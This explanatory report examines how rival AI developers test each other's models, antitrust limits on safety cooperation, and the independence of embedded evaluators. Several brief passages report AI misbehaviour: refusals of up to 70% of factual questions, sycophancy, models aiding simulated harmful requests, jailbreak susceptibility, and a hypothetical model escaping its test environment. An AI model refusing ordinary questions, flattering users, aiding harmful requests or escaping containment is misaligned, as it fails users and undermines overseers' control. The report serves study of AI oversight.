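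OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than its own at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. On one set of factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models refused much less often but made more mistakes. The test can't show which behaviour is safer, because that depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

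Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. Anthropic was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing than Claude to help simulated users with harmful requests, including ones about drugs and biological weapons. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users too readily.

The most believable results are those that favoured the competitor, such as Anthropic's report that o3 was as good as Claude or better. Readers have more reason to doubt the unfavourable findings about GPT-4o, although those may be just as accurate.

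Both companies warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. Each had developed its tests largely on its own models, which might have made the tests easier or harder for a competitor's models. Anthropic also used Claude to conduct and score many of the test conversations. The scenarios were artificial, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out.

The companies have also kept making comparisons on their own. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that automatically tests AI models for bad behaviour, and tried it on 14 models from several developers. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out narrowly ahead of GPT-5. The following month, Anthropic wrote that it suspected Claude Opus 4.5 was the best-aligned frontier model by any developer. OpenAI made a very similar claim about GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Outsiders can download Petri and rerun Anthropic's comparison,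 but they would be using a test that one of the competitors designed.

When two companies test each other, neither is neutral, though this is better than having no outside test. Suppose that a company gains 4 by publishing a damaging finding about its competitor, and the competitor loses 10. If they test each other only once, each does better by publishing, whatever the other does, and both end up losing 6. If they expect to repeat the exercise every year, both can do better by withholding damaging findings, so that neither loses anything. The companies therefore have reason to be harsh in a single test and mild in repeated ones, but not much reason to be accurate in either case.

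Each company also needs the other's permission to test its models. *Wired* reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in early August 2025, weeks before the joint publication, because it believed OpenAI staff had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, but that was its choice. An evaluator that can lose access over an unrelated dispute has a reason to be careful about what it publishes.

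### How a competitor used a safety committee

A company can also use a respected outside body against a competitor. The best-known example is *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1982. The society (ASME) is a non-profit that writes safety codes, and 46 states had made its boiler code law. The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode.

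McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the 1960s, a smaller company, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a time delay. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won an order from Brooklyn Union Gas, which had previously bought from McDonnell & Miller.

John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME, without mentioning Hydrolevel, whether a cut-off with a time delay complied with the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who could answer it without consulting the rest of the subcommittee. The reply, on ASME's stationery, warned that a delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the reply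 to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

Hydrolevel learned of the letter the following year and asked ASME to correct it. By then James had become chairman of the subcommittee. He stepped aside while the others discussed the complaint, but they upheld the meaning of the original reply, and James helped write a crucial part of ASME's new letter. In that letter, ASME acknowledged that the code did not forbid time delays, but Hydrolevel still struggled to sell its device and eventually went out of business.

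Hydrolevel sued. McDonnell & Miller settled for $750,000, and Hardin's employer, an insurance company, settled for $75,000. ASME did not settle, and the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that it was liable under antitrust law for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though it had gained nothing from their actions.

James asked a real engineering question, because whether a delay is safe depends on how long it lasts and how fast the water falls. Nobody had to falsify a test. But the two people who shaped the answer already knew whose sales it would affect, and customers saw only ASME's name on the letter.

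An AI standards body could have the same problem, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Thomas suggests that developers lend research and safety staff to the committees that write audit rules, which would bring in knowledge that few others have. The committees would also need to ask who was behind each question and keep competitors' employees out of rulings that affect a particular rival.

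### A worked dispute

Suppose Developer A says that Developer B has released a dangerous model without proper safeguards, and that A is therefore entitled to relax its own. A's evidence is that its testers tried 100 attacks on each company's product, and 40 succeeded against B's but only 5 against A's.

B replies that it relies less on making its model refuse and more on monitoring. It says it detects most attackers and blocks their accounts before they can do harm. If it stops 35 of the 40 successful attacks this way, only 5 remain and B's product is as well protected as A's. A's testers couldn't see this from outside, particularly if they stopped as soon as they got an answer.

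A now relaxes its safeguards until 30 attacks in 100 succeed. By its own figures, it is still more protective than B, so it believes it has kept its promise. But A was actually as safe as B before the change, and is now six times as easy to misuse. If B's policy has a similar clause, B can point to A and relax its own safeguards too.

Each of the facts in dispute is mostly in one company's hands, and each company gains from a particular answer.

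| What they disagree about | Who has the best evidence | Who gains from which answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is B's model dangerous without its safeguards? | B, which can run that version of the model | A gains from yes, B from no |
| Are B's safeguards comparable to A's? | B, which has the monitoring records | A gains from no, B from yes |
| Would weaker safeguards at A add to the overall risk? | A, which knows what it plans to change | A gains from no, B from yes |

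A fact-finder would need access to both companies' models and monitoring records, and would need to run the same attacks on both models with the same time and computing power. It would also need a definition of "comparable" fixed before anyone saw the results. The two companies could then argue about what the evidence meant, but neither would see the other's secrets.

The fact-finder would also have to work fast, because either product might change within weeks. The safest rule would be for A to keep its existing safeguards until the fact-finder reported. A might lose some sales by waiting if it turned out to be right about B. But if A relaxed its safeguards first and turned out to be wrong, other people might suffer irreversible harm.

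### Where rivals can take a dispute now

Courts have the strongest powers to obtain evidence, and a judge can limit who sees it, often to the lawyers and outside experts. But the accuser must usually make a plausible case before a court will use those powers. In September 2025, the AI company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had obtained trade secrets by hiring xAI's employees. The judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026, with permission to amend it, because xAI had alleged too little about what OpenAI itself had done. xAI could describe its former employees' behaviour but not what had happened inside OpenAI, much as Anthropic could count requests to Claude but not see how anyone used the answers.

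American law also lets a company sue a competitor for false advertising, but courts may be reluctant to decide which of two AI models is safer. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), the maker of a drug for premature babies sued a competitor over a scientific article that claimed better results for the competitor's drug. A federal appeals court ruled that a false advertising claim could not be based on conclusions drawn from honestly reported data about a question that scientists still dispute. Most comparisons of AI safety would probably be conclusions of this kind. Courts are also slow. The Hydrolevel ruling, for example, came 11 years after the first ASME letter.

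In private arbitration, the parties can choose arbitrators who understand the technology. In the 1980s, IBM accused the Japanese company Fujitsu of copying its mainframe software. Two arbitrators set up a secure facility where selected Fujitsu staff could examine IBM's software under strict controls and take away only the information they were allowed to use. Something similar could probably work for AI models. But both sides have to agree to arbitrate, and the outcome is usually confidential, so the two companies might be satisfied while the public still doesn't know whether either model was safe.

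The closest precedent for judging comparative safety claims is probably the National Advertising Division (NAD), which the American advertising industry set up in 1971. A company can challenge a competitor's advertisement there, and the advertiser has to show that it had good evidence for the claim. The advertiser can give the NAD confidential evidence that the challenger doesn't see. The NAD publishes its conclusions, and its fast procedure is meant to take about 20 working days.

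In 2025, the NAD reviewed Microsoft's advertising for its Copilot assistant and recommended changing or dropping a claim about productivity, because the supporting study measured only how productive people felt. A safety claim could fail in the same way if the developer's own survey or test measured something other than safety.

However, the NAD cannot force anyone to take part or comply. If an advertiser refuses, the NAD can refer the matter to the Federal Trade Commission, which may or may not act. The NAD also judges advertisements, not models, so a company with a dangerous model could avoid review by saying nothing about safety.

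Companies can use even a fair ruling to attack a rival. The NAD forbids them to use its decisions in advertising, but in October 2025 the phone company AT&T ran a campaign about how often the NAD had told its competitor T-Mobile to correct its advertisements. The NAD's parent organisation told AT&T to stop, and AT&T sued it.

| | Courts | Arbitration | National Advertising Division |
|---|---|---|---|
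| Must the accused take part? | Yes | Only if it has agreed to | No |
| Can it compel evidence? | Yes | To a limited extent | No |
| What does it decide? | Whether someone broke the law | Whatever the parties submit | Whether an advertiser can support its claim |
| Does the public see the result? | Usually | Rarely | Usually |
| Typical time | Years | Months to years | Weeks to months |

No forum appears to exist specifically for disputes about AI safety between frontier developers. JAMS, an American arbitration company, published rules for AI disputes in 2024, under which independent experts can inspect an AI system in a secure setting. The rules protect trade secrets quite well, but they apply only when the parties have agreed to use them, and they set no standard for what makes a model safe.

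Most of the relevant companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Thomas points out that it has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight, and he proposes adding all three, following the model of FINRA, the financial industry's regulator. Without them, members would be judging a fellow member, and xAI, which is not a member, could ignore the result.

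## Why is it hard for rival developers to set common standards by themselves?

Many disputes between developers would be easier to settle if the companies had agreed beforehand on what counts as adequate protection. Leading developers say they want common standards. But a company that follows a strict standard can lose business to one that doesn't, and American law limits what competitors can agree on.

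### Why careful companies cut corners

Suppose two developers, A and B, share a market worth $10 billion. If they work at the same speed, each earns $5 billion. If only one cuts corners on safety, it releases its model sooner and earns $8 billion, and the other earns $2 billion. Each company that cuts corners also makes an accident more likely, and the public backlash would hurt both companies. Suppose this added risk costs each of them $2 billion on average for every company that cuts corners. The table gives their earnings in billions of dollars, with A's first.

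| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A cuts corners | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company would earn 5 if both took care. But if B takes care, A earns 6 rather than 5 by cutting corners, and if B cuts corners, A earns 1 rather than 0 by doing the same. B faces the same choice, so both cut corners and each earns 1.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that AI developers face what economists call a collective-action problem. Some of their staff seem to agree. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

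The result depends on the figures in this example, where cutting corners brings in an extra $3 billion of sales and adds $2 billion to a company's expected losses from accidents. If both companies expected to lose more than $3 billion, each would take care whatever the other did, and they wouldn't need an agreement. Nobody knows the real figures, and the table leaves out the harm accidents would do to everyone else.

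### Checking whether a rival complies

An agreement to take care could work if each company could see whether the other was keeping to it. Suppose B promises to take care, but will cut corners for a year if it discovers that A has cheated. A gains 1 by cheating this year. If B finds out, A earns 1 next year instead of 5, a loss of 4. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 25%.

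This deterrent could fail if a short lead in AI turned into a lasting one. If A thought a year's head start would let its models speed up its research and keep it ahead for good, cheating might be worth 5 instead of 1. A would then cheat even if B were certain to find out.

An AI developer can't easily see whether a competitor ran all its tests or ignored a warning. To find out, it would need the competitor's unreleased models, training plans and test records, which the competitor wants to hide from it. The developer would also have a reason to find a violation, since this would excuse its own violations.

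Honest errors are a problem too. If five developers all kept to an agreement, but each had a 10% chance every year of appearing to cheat, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first year would be 41%. If one false alarm were enough to make the others abandon the agreement, it probably wouldn't last long.

A direct agreement between two developers doesn't give either company a good reason to accept the other's word about who broke it. Felstead argues that developers who deal directly can make binding commitments and exchange expertise more deeply than they could through an intermediary, which may be true of joint research.

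### How a standard can favour the companies that write it

A company can gain from a standard even when every requirement in it is sensible, for example because fixed costs hurt its smaller competitors more. If a testing programme costs every developer $20 million a year, it takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $40 billion and 10% of the revenue of one that earns $200 million. The larger company might therefore welcome the expense.

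A size threshold can keep common standards from burdening small developers. Anthropic's June proposals would cover only the largest developers, which is evidence against the idea that Anthropic is trying to burden small competitors with paperwork. However, a company approaching the threshold would face all the costs at once. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic has since shared a draft bill based on the proposals with members of Congress. The bill would also override some state AI laws, which could save large developers money.

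Rivals also have reason to disagree about the pass mark. Suppose A's model resists 95 attacks in 100 and B's resists 92. A pass mark of 94 would keep B's model off the market, while 90 would let both through. If nobody knows how many successful attacks it takes to cause a disaster, A can sincerely argue for 94 and still benefit from it. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter AI Central, likewise argues that a company that helps to set a safety threshold influences when a competitor's model can pass it.

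The choice of test can be harder for outsiders to question, because the same rule can be good for safety and good for the companies that proposed it. Cohere, a Canadian developer, sells models that customers run on their own computers, where no supplier can read their data or cut them off. A standard that required developers to monitor how people use their models would be difficult for Cohere to meet, but it would suit OpenAI and Anthropic, which run most of their models centrally. The rule could still be good for safety, because monitoring catches some criminals and a developer can't withdraw a model that customers already hold.

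### Cohere's charge of a cartel

Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He proposed, among other things, that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that these limits could cover the computing power used in training and the use of AI to improve AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the essay the same day.

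Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, replied the next day in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He accepted that AI needs guardrails but accused a few dominant companies, which he called "a cartel by any other name", of using fear to win permission to write everyone's rules.

Gomez compared the plan to the history of credit ratings. In 1975 the SEC gave three agencies official status for its capital rules, without publishing criteria for how others could earn it. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, he wrote, and they went on to give their top rating to bad mortgage securities. His account is broadly right but leaves out that the SEC recognised four more agencies between 1982 and 1992, all of which disappeared through mergers.

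More competition might not have improved the ratings either. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn studied the growth of Fitch, the smallest of the three. Where Fitch gained market share, the other two agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults. Opening AI evaluation to more firms could therefore be fairer to newcomers but produce laxer assessments.

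Gomez has commercial interests. Cohere is merging with the German company Aleph Alpha in a deal valuing them at about $20 billion, and it sells itself to governments as an alternative to American suppliers. In June, the US government made Anthropic block foreigners from its newest models, and Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) reports that Cohere then received a "huge number" of enquiries. The same month, Boursorama's *IA : le patron de Cohere alerte sur la dépendance technologique de l’Europe* quoted Gomez as saying that nobody would pause and that Canada and Europe should speed up. These interests don't make him wrong about who should write the rules. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he wants the public and governments to lead, in consultation with industry.

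The accused companies have defended cooperation in general but don't seem to have answered Gomez directly. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes Altman as saying it was "great for our industry" to coordinate and make sure developers had enough time to work safely. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said companies had often helped each other with safety, citing airlines as an example. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning an industry-funded Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

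A cartel is normally an agreement between competitors to raise prices, limit output or divide up customers. Developers who privately promise each other to hold back new models could be forming one, even if they all fear a disaster. Publicly calling for a slowdown or meeting to discuss safety does not create a cartel.

### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, meaning that they accept no justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. For example, two bakeries that agree on the price of bread have broken the law, but if they agree to share a delivery van, a court would look at the effects.

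Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so any developer may slow down on its own. But if several developers promise each other to slow down, a court could see this as a cartel-like limit on output. Holland & Knight warn that if a court classed the agreement as a naked restriction on output, a safety justification would probably not make it lawful.

In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and unsafe designs. The court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is unreasonable.

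Four AI subscribers used similar reasoning when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They hope to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They argue in their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

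The plaintiffs' main difficulty may be proving an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. Four executives can praise the same essay without making an agreement. The companies' later behaviour wasn't very similar either, since OpenAI released a new top model in November while Anthropic postponed a training run. However, Lehane has said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on AI risks for several weeks, and the plaintiffs will presumably want to know what they discussed.

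Competitors can also legally lobby the government together, even for laws that would hurt other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore jointly ask Congress to order a slowdown with much less legal risk than by arranging one privately.

### How a steel company packed a vote

The Supreme Court decided in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that this freedom to lobby doesn't fully extend to private standards bodies. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 the code allowed steel pipes for electrical wiring in buildings. Indian Head, which made plastic pipes, asked the association to approve those too.

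An expert panel agreed, but a majority of the members present at the association's annual meeting had to confirm the change. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of the steel pipes, and other steel companies recruited 230 new members to vote against it. Allied alone recruited 155, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and a sales director's wife. The steel companies spent over $100,000 to get them there. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. Members voted against the plastic pipes by 394 to 390.

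Indian Head sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. Allied argued that it was only trying to influence a code that governments would adopt. The Supreme Court ruled against Allied, seven to two, because the association was a private body whose members included companies with money at stake, and no public official had made the decision.

The steel companies also claimed that plastic pipes gave off toxic fumes in a fire. This may have been a fair concern, but most of the people they recruited lacked the technical knowledge to judge it. The companies broke none of the association's written rules. In *Hydrolevel*, two insiders were enough to turn a safety code against a competitor, but Allied did it openly, by paying for votes.

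A 2004 US law gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust suits. If a body notifies the government of its work, courts judge that work under the rule of reason, and the body pays only actual damages if it loses, not triple. To qualify, it must have open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. The law doesn't extend this protection to the companies that take part, so a developer that packed an AI standards committee could still be held liable, as Allied was.

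### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

Most safety cooperation is very different from an agreement to fix output. An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, distinguishes exchanging technical warnings from discussing what competitors will build and when they will release it. The table applies that distinction to AI.

| Type of cooperation | Example | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
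| Sharing technical threat information | Warning others about a new jailbreak | Low |
| Testing each other's public models | The OpenAI and Anthropic exchange of 2025 | Fairly low |
| Writing a common safety test | Agreeing how to measure help with biological weapons | Depends on who takes part and whom the test excludes |
| Sharing plans for unreleased models | Telling competitors what next month's model can do | High |
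| Agreeing on pace, output or release dates | Promising that nobody will start a larger training run before June | Highest |

The same message can contain both safety information and commercially sensitive information. Suppose a developer warns its competitors that an unreleased model has escaped from its test environment. The competitors need to know how it got out, but they would also learn that the developer's next model is unusually capable. The developer could reveal less by describing the flaw in the environment and leaving out the model's test scores and release date.

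Passing sensitive information through a third party does not always protect rivals from antitrust claims. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a case against Atlantic City casino-hotels that had allegedly given private price and booking data to the same software company, which then recommended room rates. Another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case in Las Vegas, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). An AI standards body that collected release plans and advised members on timing could face a similar claim.

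### What US officials said in autumn 2026

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. On 15 September he said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He said this sounded like "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion.

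Two days later Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, was more welcoming. He said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the administration was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover threats from AI.

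In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. A company can describe a virus to its competitors without revealing its prices, costs or plans. In 2015, Congress explicitly exempted this kind of sharing from antitrust law. Neither measure was written to cover a slowdown in AI development, and a promise to delay a model is not threat information.

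Former Biden administration officials largely agreed with the Trump administration. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that real cooperation on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

The developers disagree about what antitrust relief they need. Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. But in October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Some senators had already tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold's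 (2026) *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

Companies also lack general guidance on working with competitors. The agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on the subject in December 2024. Ferguson opposes an exemption, but he favours clearer rules and voted against the withdrawal. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, and in July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the work as still under way. As of late November, the agencies don't appear to have published new guidelines or an AI version of the 2014 statement.

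In the meantime, a company can ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter. The company describes what it plans to do, and the department states whether it currently intends to sue. In 2000, the department told an electricity research group in such a letter that it could share information about cyber threats, 14 years before the general statement on such sharing. A group of AI developers could request a letter about a plan to exchange accident reports.

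Business review letters from the Department of Justice don't stop the FTC, a state or a private plaintiff from suing, and the department can withdraw them. It relaunched the letter programme on 8 July 2026, and four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had given in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*).

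### The arguments over a safe harbour

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that uncertainty about antitrust law can discourage developers from cooperation that a court would probably allow. He suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. He concludes that developers need a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from legal action if it keeps to listed conditions.

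The subscribers' lawsuit supports his argument, because friendly words from Woodward can't prevent private claims. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had cost 20 million subscribers $1 each per month for a year. The damages would be $240 million, or $720 million after tripling. A cautious lawyer could reasonably advise a company to stay out of the discussion.

An existing law limits damages for some joint research to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, if they are open to review and end after a set time. He also suggests an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow exemption of this kind in July.

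Opponents think the law already allows the useful kinds of cooperation, so an exemption would mainly protect the harmful ones. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". The companies had also been publicly discussing their legal worries for years, but none had asked Woodward for a meeting by the time he spoke, which counts against them.

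A more serious objection is that a common standard for AI could become the most that any developer does, and a safe harbour might make this harder to punish. There have been similar cases in the car industry. In 1969, the US government accused the big American carmakers of having agreed for years not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. They settled without admitting it. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. Engineers had discussed these matters in ordinary technical meetings.

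Legal protection for sharing threat information and for joint testing seems worthwhile, provided that smaller developers can take part and the companies keep records of what they share. A safe harbour for slowdowns is harder to justify because somebody would have to decide whether the danger was real and when the pause should end. Felstead's conditions would achieve little if the developers made those decisions themselves. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of contributors whether slowdowns needed special protection or existing law was enough.

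### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It has helped these companies agree on vocabulary and publish advice about testing. It also set up a fund for independent safety research, which started with about $10 million. At the list prices OpenAI used for its own staff, that sum would cover one heavy user's AI use for less than two years, so the fund could support useful studies but not a rival testing programme.

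The Forum's most practical achievement may be a low-risk kind of cooperation. Under an agreement announced in March 2025, members share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. But Felstead found very few public details about how the agreement works, so outsiders can't tell how often members use it or whether it has prevented any harm.

The members fund and control the Forum, which limits what it can do with the information they share. If one member reported an embarrassing accident, the others might learn from it, but the Forum would have little reason to publish the report and risk losing that member's trust. A member that disliked a proposed standard could resist it within the Forum or leave. The Forum also has no power over SpaceXAI or the Chinese developers, which are not members.

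Even if all six members agreed on a strict rule about release dates, adopting it through the Forum wouldn't remove the antitrust problem. The Forum probably doesn't currently qualify for the 2004 protection, because it admits only frontier developers and so lacks the required balance of interests. It could give votes to customers, smaller developers and independent researchers, but its members would then have to accept standards they had voted against.

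## How independent are the outside evaluators that developers invite in?

A developer that wants a more credible check than its own or a competitor's can invite in an outside evaluator. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. These evaluators don't sell frontier models, so they have less reason than a rival to praise or attack one. But the developers chose them, and the terms differ widely from one evaluator to the next.

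### Seven things to check

"Independent" is a vague word, and a developer and its critics can both use it sincerely about the same evaluator. It is easier to judge when we break it into seven questions:

- Who selects the evaluator and the people on its team?
- Who pays for the work?
- Who sets the questions?
- What may the evaluator see, and whom may it talk to?
- What may it publish, and who can remove passages?
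- Who can end the work early?
- Where do the evaluator's staff work next?

The Gujarat trial suggests that who chooses and pays an auditor matters a lot, because the same audit firms reported far more honestly at factories that neither chose nor paid them. What an evaluator is allowed to test can matter just as much. An evaluator allowed to test only whether a released chatbot refuses dangerous requests could do excellent work and still miss a model that misbehaves during training.

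The question about later jobs matters because the field is small. In 2025, Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, led an influential paper on monitoring AI models' reasoning. Both later joined OpenAI. An evaluator who hopes to make a similar move has a reason not to annoy a possible employer. But such moves also spread expertise, and these two aren't evidence against Korbak or Balesni.

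Evaluators can be almost completely independent if they can work without the developer's help. METR tested the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 with "no company involvement", according to a list of past evaluations beside its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It could do this because anyone can download those models, but working without the companies also meant that it could not see how the models had been trained.

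An evaluator that is strong in one respect can still add little if it is weak in another. In the earlier example, a developer approved 700 safe models and 240 unsafe ones, and a checker that caught 80% of the unsafe ones raised confidence in the rest to 94%. If the developer's terms keep the evaluator from testing half of the unsafe models, it catches 40% of them, and confidence rises only to 83%. If redactions also hide half of what it finds, the public learns of only 20% of the unsafe models, and confidence is 78%, four points higher than with the developer's word alone.

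### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call their four levels of assurance for audits AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Whether claims about a particular system hold up, if that information is accurate |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | How well the company manages its risks overall, as well as how its systems perform |
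| AAL-3 | Takes few assumptions for granted and examines the full range of systems and processes | Much the same, with considerably less doubt about what the company left out |
| AAL-4 | Has enough evidence to test the company's honesty too | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important |

For example, a developer might claim that it monitors all the AI agents its staff use. At AAL-1, an auditor could read the monitoring records the company supplied and confirm that they support the claim. At AAL-2, the auditor could also interview staff and look for agents missing from those records. The auditor could rule out deliberate concealment only at AAL-4.

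Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI later invited in. These contributors know the work well, but they could also benefit if audits became standard.

A high level doesn't guarantee independence, because an auditor could read every company document and still soften its report to keep the client. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a procedure that lets a company correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. When the public can see only a redacted report, they suggest that auditors give the full one to the company's board and sometimes to regulators.

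### The evaluators' own conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter, published on 18 September, about what evaluators need when they work inside a developer. More than 100 people had signed it at publication, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

- The developer does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and makes no payment that depends on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
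- The developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the board without a filter, and the developer can redact only for a limited time and to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
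- Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
- Evaluators have the same access as the developer's highly privileged staff, including the same offices and systems, and can talk to relevant employees one to one.

These conditions are demanding, but they let the developer choose its evaluator and pay it a flat fee. Enron didn't pay Arthur Andersen according to what the auditors found, yet the partners in Houston still had good reason to keep the client happy. The condition about secure funding would reduce this problem, though the signatories don't specify where the money should come from.

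Some signatories run evaluation organisations and would gain work and influence if developers agreed to their requests. Outsiders can still easily assess each request on its merits by comparing it with the terms of an actual agreement.

### From pledge to negotiation

Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in his essay of 12 September. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI that day and promised "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

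According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, developers used to call in outside reviewers shortly before a model's public release. Some reviewers had less than a week. They could test the finished model but could not watch for misbehaviour during training or while the developer's own staff were using it. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has pointed out that outsiders also need training records to tell whether a developer trained its model specifically to do well on a test.

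The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

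Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information redacted, not to approve the full text of reports.

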